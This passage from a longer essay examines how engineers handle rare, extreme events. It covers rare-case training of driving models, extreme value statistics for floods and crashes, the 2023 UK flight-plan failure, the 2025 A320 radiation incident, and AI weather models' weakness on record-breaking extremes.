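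That kind of compression doesn't help with rarity. A pump with a single sensor has very few variables, but if it jams once in a million starts, its records will contain almost no examples of jamming. Driving involves both many variables and rare events, and Liu and Feng point out that each problem makes the other harder to solve. Statistical methods that sample more rare events work for short scenes with a few vehicles, but can become extremely noisy as the number of variables grows. Neural networks can handle many variables, but they need examples of the rare events.

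### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to make rare examples a larger share of the training data, by repeating them or dropping ordinary ones. Engineers can instead multiply the loss on rare examples by a large number. On average, repeating an example a hundred times has the same effect on the gradient as multiplying its loss by a hundred.

Someone first has to decide which examples to train the network on. Liu and Feng warn against using only crashes, because a network must also learn from near misses, in which the driver avoided a crash. Much of a crash recording may also show ordinary driving, until another road user does something dangerous.

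Each method has drawbacks. Bai, Yang and colleagues note in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) that repeating rare examples can lead to overfitting, where a network fits the accidental details of those examples. Dropping ordinary examples throws away information. Evenly balancing the million images above would mean keeping 100 images of people lying in the road and 100 others, and discarding 999,800.

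Reweighting often produces many false alarms. If engineers weight the rare images so heavily that they count as much in total as the common ones, a situation with a one in 10,000 chance of danger will come out as 50 percent. Dividing the predicted odds by the weight corrects this, but it doesn't make the network any better at telling dangerous situations from safe ones. When danger is this rare, the network has to be extremely good at that. If 100 out of a million situations are dangerous, an alarm that catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones and goes off in only 1 percent of the safe ones will catch 99 and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

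To reduce the false alarms, Bai and colleagues train in stages. One model discards situations that are obviously safe, and a more complex one sorts the rest, so each works with less lopsided data. They then adjust the final layers using only the runs that ended in a failure. They report fewer missed dangers and false alarms than with standard methods on data with more than 10,000 safe examples for each dangerous one. But if the first model discards a dangerous situation, the later stages cannot recover it. The tests also used a simulated moon lander and walking robot, for which researchers can generate more failures by running the simulation longer, which they can't do with real crashes.

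Another option is to penalise danger directly, as NVIDIA's engineers did in the last stage of training *Alpamayo-R1*. In this stage, the model generates paths and a scoring formula rewards the better ones. When the engineers added a safety term that included a penalty for predicted collisions, the rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 6.2 to 3.7 percent. The average distance from the human driver's path hardly changed, at 1.92 metres without the safety term and 1.94 with it, so that measure alone would not have shown the improvement. The engineers also chose many of the training clips for this stage because the model's preferences differed most from the scoring formula on them, and mixed in a similar number of random clips to keep the data varied.

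### Synthetic examples

When rare examples are scarce, engineers can try to make more. Dashboard cameras record many unusual events, but only from the front, while driving models often need several camera views. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a program that estimates how the car was moving and generates video for the missing side and rear cameras. They trained the driving model Alpamayo-R1 further on these videos, then had it drive through 53 rare events in a simulator.

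| Further training of Alpamayo-R1 | Average driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen examples | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with real views | 0.764 | 0% |

The generated views worked almost as well as real ones. But about 85 percent of the rise in the score came from the randomly chosen examples, so the rare events added much less than a comparison with the original model suggests. The collision percentages also appear to come from small numbers of events, so one or two collisions could change them considerably.

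More synthetic data didn't always help. When Liu and colleagues added views generated from Waymo's recordings, scores rose for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections, leaving the overall average unchanged. They attribute the fall to traffic cones and people directing traffic, which were common at the test intersections but rare in Waymo's recordings.

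The events in this study were real, and the program filled in only what the other cameras might have seen. If a cyclist was riding alongside the car, out of view of the front camera, the program had no information about the cyclist. A program that generates whole events has a more serious problem. It was also trained on data with few rare cases, so it may produce plausible variations of familiar events without ever producing the rare one that matters. Engineers also generate rare events to test finished systems, where the aim is to find failures rather than prevent them.

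### Transfer from broadly trained models

Driving footage used to train a network may not include a single mattress on a motorway. A very large collection of images and text probably includes many mattresses, so a model trained on it might recognise one on the road and respond sensibly. Several teams have therefore built driving systems on such models. After recognising an object, though, the system still has to choose the right manoeuvre and carry it out.

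Waymo's engineers built the WOD-E2E dataset to measure how well models handle rare driving scenes. They found its 4,021 clips by searching driving records for events such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control, then having people review the results. In a check on 6.39 million miles of records, the automatic search picked out 6,888 miles and reviewers kept about 30 percent of them, or roughly one mile in 3,000 of the total. American road deaths occur about once in 91 million miles, so the scenes this dataset counts as rare are about 30,000 times more common than road deaths.

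For each test clip, experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model gets the rating of a path it follows closely and less if it strays, but never below 4, even if it turns right when every rated path turns left. Xu and colleagues published these results:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | broadly trained language model | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | diffusion model (turns random noise into paths) | 7.779 |
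| HMVLM | broadly trained language model | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | diffusion model | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | broadly trained language model | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | small image network | 7.543 |

Poutine, AutoVLA and HMVLM were all built on versions of the same language model. Poutine and AutoVLA were both broadly trained, but Poutine came first and AutoVLA was close to last. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, also notes that results on Waymo's clips vary more among models that use language. The choice of training reward may explain Poutine's lead. Its developers used the expert-based score itself, while AutoVLA's used distance from the recorded path. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra driving data helps language-based models. HMVLM's result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because it used only Waymo's clips and still beat AutoVLA, which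 also used two other datasets.

Training on rare scenes improved a model's score only slightly in a separate test. The model, based on Google's Gemini Flash, scored 7.14 before training on the Waymo clips and 7.22 afterwards. Giving it more camera views added another 0.08, and generating several paths added 0.09.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* model writes a short explanation before it chooses a path, for example that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers. The company had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and used 700,000 clips with written explanations to train the model to do this. On difficult scenes, the best of six paths was off by 0.868 metres on average, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained without explanations. On ordinary scenes, explanations reduced the error less, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

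The model's explanations don't always match the path it chooses. After the first round of training, they matched only 62 percent of the time. In one example, the model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but in the path it produced, the car stopped and never started again. Further training that rewarded agreement raised the figure to 85 percent, so about one explanation in seven still didn't match.

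Comparing a model's path with a recording also can't show how the model would handle the results of its own decisions. If the car brakes late, for example, it reaches a situation that the human driver never faced. NVIDIA therefore also tested Alpamayo-R1 in a simulator, on 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The car left the road in 11 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for the version without explanations. The rate of close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, but each figure has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, and the engineers excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the original path, because the simulated images became unreliable.

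NVIDIA has since released larger and smaller models. Its model card, *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), gives a release date of 4 August 2026 for a model with 34 billion weights. NVIDIA reports that this model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in a simulator on 913 scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for an earlier model, so the two ranges overlap. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) covers a version with 2 billion weights, small enough to run in a car, and reports that practice in a simulator improved its driving performance by 48.9 percent over the best version without it. This result compares two of NVIDIA's own models in simulation and doesn't give a crash rate on real roads.

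Collecting more ordinary driving data may bring diminishing returns, at least by the usual measure, average error. With a small version of *Alpamayo-R1*, going from 100,000 to 500,000 clips cut the average error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, but going to 2 million cut it only to 0.874. The engineers kept the amount of training the same throughout, so the model may not have made full use of the extra clips. Four times as many clips should also contain about four times as many rare events, but because the test covered driving in general, even a large improvement on those events would barely change the average.

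## Estimating events larger than any on record, and events of a kind never recorded

Engineers planning a power plant beside a river may have fifty years of water levels and need to estimate the chance of a flood well above the highest on record. They can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, to fit a curve to only the largest values. A model fitted to every daily reading won't help much, because its average error depends mostly on ordinary days.

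### Extending the tail of a record

*NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on predicting road crashes, describes two common ways of choosing the largest values. With block maxima, engineers studying floods take the highest water level in each year, so fifty years give fifty values. With peaks over threshold, they set a high threshold u and keep every flood that exceeds it, even when several occur in one year.

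For peaks over threshold, the central result is a formula for how far a flood of height X rises beyond u:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the fraction of floods above u that exceed u by more than y. The scale σ reflects the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the probability falls as y grows. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the highest possible flood is σ/|ξ| above u. When ξ is positive, there is no maximum and the tail is heavier than when ξ is zero.

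Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that, for nearly all distributions in common use, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this formula. The engineers therefore need σ and ξ, but not the distribution of ordinary water levels.

Suppose the threshold is 5 feet above the normal level, σ is 1 foot, and the plant's flood wall is 15 feet high. A flood then tops the wall if y is more than 10.

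| Shape ξ | Floods more than 2 feet over the threshold | Floods more than 10 feet over it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.8% | none |
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.0045% |
| 0.2 | 18.6% | 0.41% |
| 0.4 | 23.0% | 1.8% |

If the river passes the threshold once a year on average, water tops the wall about once in 22,000 years when ξ is 0 and about once in 240 years when ξ is 0.2. The record is a poor guide to which value is right. In fifty floods, we'd expect about seven to go more than 2 feet over the threshold if ξ is 0 and about nine if it is 0.2, and chance could easily produce either count in either case.

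With the usual fitting method, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of floods above the threshold. For fifty floods and an estimate of 0.1, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which covers every value of ξ in the table. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side of the estimate would take about 465 floods, or 465 years of records. Engineers can improve the estimate by adding data from similar rivers or evidence of old floods, such as marks on buildings and layers of silt, but they have to argue that each addition belongs with the rest of the data.

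When ξ is positive, a flood that breaks the record is also likely to exceed it by more. According to the formula, a flood that has reached v above the threshold will rise a further (σ + ξv)/(1 − ξ) on average. When ξ is 0, this is 1 foot at any height. When ξ is 0.2, it is 1.25 feet at the threshold and 3.75 feet at the top of the wall. A safety margin of one foot above the highest flood on record is therefore much harder to justify when ξ is 0.2.

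### Independence, stability and a single cause

The standard error above assumes that the floods are independent. A single wet fortnight may push the river over the threshold four times, and an engineer who counts four floods will think the record is more informative than it is. The usual remedy is to keep only the highest peak from each wet spell.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If a town upstream has paved over its fields, rain now reaches the river faster than it did when most of the floods in the record happened. Statisticians can let the parameters vary with measured conditions. For example, *NsBM-GAT* cites a model of crashes during lane changes in which the risk depends on speed and spacing. But letting the parameters vary means estimating more of them from the same few extremes.

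The hardest assumption to check is that the extreme event will have the same physical cause as the ones on record. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes a more general version, that the process behaves smoothly enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. Data from fifty floods caused by rain cannot be used to estimate the wave that would follow if an upstream dam collapsed. Even an excellent fit to the recorded floods might not reveal the problem. A change of behaviour can also make the estimate too high, for instance if the river spills over a wide plain at 12 feet and hardly rises after that.

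### Estimating crashes from near misses

Road engineers use the same formula to estimate crash rates at places with few crashes. One common measure of a near miss is the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. Two cars 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres a second have a time to collision of 2 seconds. A crash has a time to collision of zero, the extreme value of a quantity that cameras can record every day.

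An early extreme value study, by Songchitruksa and Tarko in 2006, examined right-angle crashes at city intersections. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* recounts that they measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. Older methods assumed a fixed number of near misses for every crash. The extreme value approach doesn't make that assumption or need crash records.

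Suppose cameras at an intersection record 1,000 encounters a year with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds. A crash lies y = 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold, so the expected number of crashes a year is 1,000 times the result of the formula. That is 6.7 if ξ is 0 and about one if ξ is −0.1, while crashes are impossible if ξ is −0.2.

The data here are much better than for the river. A thousand near misses determine ξ to within about 0.06, so one year of recording would distinguish these three cases fairly well. But the answer also depends on where the engineers put the threshold. If they set it at 4 seconds, the data will include a lot of routine braking, to which the formula doesn't apply. If they set it at half a second, there will be few encounters left.

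*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) warns that choosing the threshold arbitrarily can bias the result. Its model estimates the threshold along with its other parameters, using one curve for ordinary near misses and the excess formula for extreme ones. It also combines data from three intersections with traffic lights in Surrey, British Columbia. Of the five versions tested, the one with a lognormal curve for ordinary near misses gave the most accurate crash estimates.

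Newer work takes near misses from different sources. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes a study that used automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) takes its near misses from a traffic simulation, so its estimates also depend on whether simulated drivers have near misses in the same way real drivers do.

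Near misses and crashes can still have different causes. In most near misses, somebody notices the danger and brakes or swerves, but in some crashes nobody does, because a driver is asleep or looking at a phone. If those crashes make up a large share of the total, the near misses come from a different process, and collecting more of them won't help predict crashes.

Actual crash counts from a single intersection are a weak check on the estimate. Three crashes in a year are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 a year, which includes both the estimates of one and 6.7. The method is probably more reliable for comparing two similar intersections than for predicting the number of crashes at either.

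### Taleb's two arguments

Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) defines a black swan as an event with three properties. It lies outside normal expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people come up with explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for a thousand days. Each meal is further evidence that the farmer is a friend, so the turkey has the most evidence of this just before the farmer kills it.

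He also makes an argument about heavy tails, which concerns the size of events more than their kind. Adding the tallest person in the world to a group of a thousand people hardly changes their average height, but adding the richest person greatly increases their average wealth. For quantities like wealth, the true average depends on very rare values that even a long record may not contain, so the average of the record can be badly wrong.

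The average damage in a record of accidents can be far below the long-run average. Suppose the worst 20 percent of accidents cause 80 percent of all damage, the worst 20 percent of those cause 80 percent of that damage, and so on. This is a Pareto distribution with ξ of about 0.86, in which the worst 0.1 percent of accidents cause about 38 percent of the long-run damage. A record of 1,000 accidents has a 37 percent chance of including none that bad, and its average will then typically be at least 38 percent too low. If the damage instead followed the formula with ξ at 0 and a threshold of zero, the worst 0.1 percent would cause less than 1 percent of the damage. If ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite average.

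Taleb concludes that people facing heavy tails should put less effort into estimating the probability of extreme events and more into limiting their harm. A specialist in extreme values could reply that a heavy tail just means a positive shape parameter ξ, which can be estimated like any other parameter, and that physical limits bound most real tails. I expect this reply to work for near misses at a busy intersection, where there are thousands of observations.

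It works less well for the river, because fifty floods were too few to determine whether the tail of the distribution ends below the top of the wall or extends far above it.

The two problems need different remedies. More data and better fitting can improve an estimate of ξ, but no value of ξ for rain floods can account for the collapse of a dam, which someone has to identify as a possible cause of flooding.

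### The chance that the next event is of a new type

Statisticians can estimate how often new types of events will occur without knowing what those types will be. The method dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good were breaking German codes, and Good published it in 1953. If n incidents include N₁ types that have each occurred exactly once, the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is about N₁/n. For an airline database of 100,000 incidents in which 500 types appear once each, that probability is about 0.5 percent.

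To see why, suppose we remove one incident from the database. Its type is missing from the other 99,999 only if that type occurred once, which is true of 500 incidents in 100,000. Algebra leads to the same estimate. A type with probability p occurs exactly once in n incidents with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the expected share of incidents whose type occurred once, Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). The next incident is of a new type if that type was absent n times and then occurs, which has probability Σ p(1 − p)^n over all types. When n is large, the two sums are almost equal.

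The airline should therefore expect about five new types in its next 1,000 incidents. The calculation uses only the number of times each type has occurred, so the airline can't learn from it what the new types will be or how severe they will be. The 500 one-off types might all be trivial, such as coffee spilled on a radio panel, while the next new one destroys an aircraft. If damage is heavy-tailed, that one event could cause more damage than all the other incidents in the database combined.

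The estimate also depends on how finely the airline sorts its incidents. If it uses twenty broad categories, each will contain many incidents, so N₁ and the estimated chance of a new kind of incident will both be zero. The next incident must also come from the same process as the earlier ones, so the estimate is unreliable just after the airline buys a new type of aircraft or installs new software.

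### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan shut down the computer system that processes flight plans for UK airspace. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reports that the plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, met international standards. Before the plan reached the UK, a European system added waypoints, the named positions that define a route.

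The UK system had to find the part of the route inside UK airspace. It identified the entry point correctly, then looked for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates were missing from that plan because the European system had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The system therefore accepted an exit point that came long before the entry point.

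Since no aircraft can leave UK airspace before entering it, the software treated the result as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers intended. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and also disconnected. Both were down within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period. Automatic processing was out for about six hours, and the failure affected more than 700,000 people. The CAA panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

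NATS, the company that runs the system, found that the failure required six features to coincide in one plan, including duplicate names on either side of UK airspace and an exit point missing from the original plan. The system had handled over 15 million plans without that combination occurring. The six features surely aren't independent, but if they were, and each occurred in one plan in sixteen, all six would coincide about once in 17 million plans. A combination of fairly common features can therefore be rare enough not to appear in years of use.

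Those 15 million plans were also weaker evidence than they seem. By the rule of three, they exclude only failure rates above one in 5 million plans, with 95 percent confidence. The system had taken just under five years to process them, so a rate of one in 5 million would mean a failure about every twenty months on average.

The underlying hazard was familiar, although NATS argued correctly that the combination was extremely difficult to predict and that nobody could test every combination. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, and NATS had given the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, a design document that covered duplicates. The programmers left out the step for handling them by mistake. The panel would have expected the two companies to check that the finished software contained it. Replaying large numbers of old flight plans was unlikely to expose the omission,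 but a tester checking that step would probably have found the fault, because the test would have required inventing a plan in which the step mattered.

### The A320 fleet action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, gives the duration as four to five seconds. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's account, republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries.

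Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. The affected computer moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify it before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order, describes the worst case as a movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's strength. For most aircraft, the fix was to return to the previous version of the software.

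Computers store numbers as ones and zeros, and radiation can corrupt this data when a particle strikes a memory cell and turns one into the other. Engineers call this a single event upset. For example, the number 2 is 00000010 in eight binary digits, and if the second digit from the left flips, it becomes 01000010, which is 66.

Whether an upset caused the JetBlue incident is still uncertain. Wise (2026), in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*, traces a particle from an exploding star to the aircraft's computer and says investigators had ruled out everything else. The NTSB is more cautious, calling the software design a possible contributing factor and describing the investigation as ongoing. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, questions the solar explanation because no burst of solar particles was under way that day, and considers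 a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely.

The hazard was well known. EASA's *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021), a bulletin first issued in 2012, lists fly-by-wire controls among the systems that this radiation could affect. EASA asked manufacturers to address the risk but concluded that it was not an unsafe condition requiring mandatory action. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau had earlier noted, in *Single event effect general risk to avionics*, that there was no specific certification requirement for such effects.

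In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes a defence from his work on the Airbus A380's landing gear. The software kept three copies of all critical data, so that if a particle changed one, the other two would reveal the error. He suspects that the new A320 software added a function without enough of this protection, though he admits that this is a guess. He is also surprised that the trouble came so soon after the software's release, and infers that upsets are fairly common and that most designs cope with them.

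Whether the incident counts as new also depends on how analysts categorize events. In 2008, the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched the aircraft down and injured more than 100 people. According to SIDC, the Australian investigators traced that event to false sensor data and a software limitation, and considered a particle strike extremely unlikely. An analyst who uses the category "flight computer pitches the nose down because of bad data" would count the JetBlue incident as a repeat, while one who records the source of the bad data might count it as the first of its type.

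### The dispute over the term "black swan"

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, argued in 2012 that people in industry and government use the image of the black swan as an excuse to wait for an accident before addressing the risk. In her view, analysts should look for warning signs and near misses and combine them with engineering knowledge, even when there are too few accidents for statistics.

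The Fukushima nuclear accident supports her complaint. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but it kept defences designed for about 6 metres. The 2011 tsunami was about 14 metres high. Even the attacks of September 2001 had a partial precedent. French authorities believed that the men who hijacked an Air France airliner in 1994 meant to crash it in Paris.

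Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, keeps the term "black swan" but applies it to any extreme event that is surprising given what the people concerned know and believe. He describes three types: events that nobody knew could happen, events that some people knew about but the risk analysts didn't, and events that the analysts listed but dismissed as too unlikely. Neither the UK failure nor the A320 incident was a black swan in the strict sense. The UK failure is close to the second type, because the knowledge was in a design document but not in the program. The A320 incident, if radiation did cause it, is closer to a risk that experts had listed and thought they had under control.

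Defenders of the term can reply that almost anything looks foreseeable afterwards, which is the third part of Taleb's definition. Suppose a safety department receives a thousand plausible warnings in ten years and one of them comes true. Investigators will find that warning in the files, but the department could not have told it apart from the other 999 beforehand, and might not have had the resources to act on them all. People can also know about a general hazard without knowing which systems it will affect. EASA knew that particles could disturb flight controls, but it doesn't follow that anyone knew one version of one computer's software was vulnerable.

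This reply is reasonable when warnings are vague and precautions are expensive. It is much weaker for the UK failure, where NATS had already asked for the precaution and the programmers only had to include it. It is also weak when one precaution protects against many causes, as when keeping three copies of a number reveals a corrupted one whether the cause was a cosmic ray or a faulty chip.

A similar precaution for flight plans would be to set aside any plan that shuts down the main system, rather than pass it to the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the same plan from reaching the backup. But setting plans aside has risks too, because later messages may update a plan that has been set aside, and NATS pointed out that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was faulty or many. Shutting down was itself a general precaution, which kept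 suspect data away from controllers even though nobody had predicted this particular error. NATS found no safety incidents that day as a result of the failure.

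## What weather forecasting shows about trained models and record-breaking events

Weather forecasting is one of the few fields where researchers can compare a trained model with a good alternative on rare events. Models trained on past weather and models based on physics forecast the same heatwaves and storms days ahead, and instruments then measure what happened. Researchers also have many events to compare, because a heatwave that is extremely rare in any one town happens somewhere in the world most years.

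### Physics-based and trained forecasts

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each. It uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how these conditions will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a cell, such as individual clouds. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose cells are roughly 10 km wide.

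A trained model replaces these equations with a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, usually six. To forecast further ahead, the model takes each output as its next input. Most of the training examples come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Trained models do very well on the usual scores. Google's GraphCast beat HRES on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026). But these scores are mostly averages over the whole globe and every day of the test, so extreme events have little effect on them.

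Forecasters express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, that start from slightly different conditions. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members. If 10 of them predict more than 100 mm of rain, the forecast probability of that much rain is about 20 percent. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that in forecasts made less than a day before extreme rain in Dubai in April 2024, the members ranged from 20 mm to almost 200 mm. Dubai Airport measured 144 mm.

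### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

When a trained model forecasts an extreme storm correctly, it is hard to tell which past storms the forecast relied on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, investigated this by removing the likely candidates before training NVIDIA's model FourCastNet. They took ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and deleted every snapshot in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest categories.

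As a control, the researchers trained another version on data that kept the strong cyclones but left out a random quarter of the rest. They trained two more versions without the strong cyclones from one ocean basin, the North Atlantic for one version and the western Pacific for the other, and a fifth version on all the data. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

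One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day in 2023. The full version and the control both predicted this strengthening about a day late, but in almost all their forecasts the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, which corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5. In every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. The pattern was similar across the 20 storms. Even when a forecast started from an already strong cyclone, this version weakened it towards the range of its training data.

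All the versions were about equally accurate for ordinary weather, and the version trained without strong cyclones was also about as accurate as the full version on cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones. An engineer looking only at the usual scores would have had no reason to suspect that it would forecast Category 5 storms as much weaker than they were.

Removing only one basin's strong cyclones from the training data did much less harm. Both versions trained this way forecast that every test storm in the affected basin would strengthen, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hectopascals. The version trained without the western Pacific's strong cyclones did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there. It did worse on the other 10, perhaps because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from.

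The likely reason is that cyclones in both oceans work the same way. They draw their energy from warm, moist air, and very low pressure goes with very strong winds near the centre. Even the model trained without strong tropical cyclones had many examples of pressure below 988 hectopascals, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach it. But those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their winds follow a different pattern. These examples didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones.

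In a later article about the experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether building more physical laws into trained models would help them extrapolate. It might, but the experiment only weakly supports the idea. In real cyclones, pressure and wind stay closely balanced. Forecasts from both the full version and the one trained without strong cyclones broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, so breaking it does not explain why only one version failed.

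The experiment tested one model on one kind of storm. It was a severe test because the model had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 with no examples in between, whereas many real records exceed the previous one by a small margin.

Another kind of model has had some success beyond its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained StormGen on rainfall in south-east Texas, leaving out the 96 most extreme storm periods in the record, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the first hours of rain from each, and it generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of these were within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity. But the researchers had set the program to produce extreme storms, so the test shows that it can generate a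 plausible one, which is useful for planning flood defences, but not that it can predict when one is coming.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

The Dubai storm was a natural version of the experiment with one basin removed. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the training data's maximum for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, a Chinese model, got the time and place right but forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead.

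A model could forecast a local record by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place, or by drawing on equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north, some with more rain than Dubai had, so the Dubai storm was a grey swan for the city but not for the Northern Hemisphere.

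The researchers found no sign that GraphCast could extrapolate. It did poorly on the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type in 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours, even though such amounts were within the range of its worldwide training data. Other trained models assessed in *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of South Asian monsoon forecasts, had a similar weakness. They predicted days with over 50 mm of rain less often than such days occurred.

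The evidence for translocation in GraphCast is circumstantial, because retraining it without the similar storms would have cost too much. The researchers showed that its forecast for Dubai depends partly on conditions as far away as the eastern Atlantic and eastern Pacific, but this doesn't show that GraphCast learned about heavy rain from distant storms. The FourCastNet experiment is better evidence that trained models can learn this way.

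Physics-based forecasts also indicated that the Dubai storm could be extreme. Magnusson and colleagues report that, starting ten days before the storm, the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was at or above the highest value in 1,800 earlier forecasts for that time of year. The signal appeared in forecasts from ECMWF's own trained model, AIFS, one or two days later.

### Heat, cold and wind records

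*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every place on land outside Antarctica where the weather in 2018 or 2020 beat the local record for that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This is a better basis for general conclusions than a few well-known storms. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events, because a single heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points. Because the records are kept by calendar month, an unusually mild January day can also count as a heat record.

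For temperature over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, Huawei's trained model, at nearly all lead times. The trained models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if their predictions had a soft limit at each place. HRES's errors grew much less with the margin, and hardly at all for cold records.

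Testing models only on records that were actually broken can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often, because its false alarms aren't counted. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better. It also did better in 2018, and against versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for everyday forecasting.

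The trained models also tended to be wrong about the same records, much as Knight and Leveson's student programs tended to fail on the same inputs. If none of three trained models predicts a record, a forecaster should therefore not treat their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence.

### Averages and single runs

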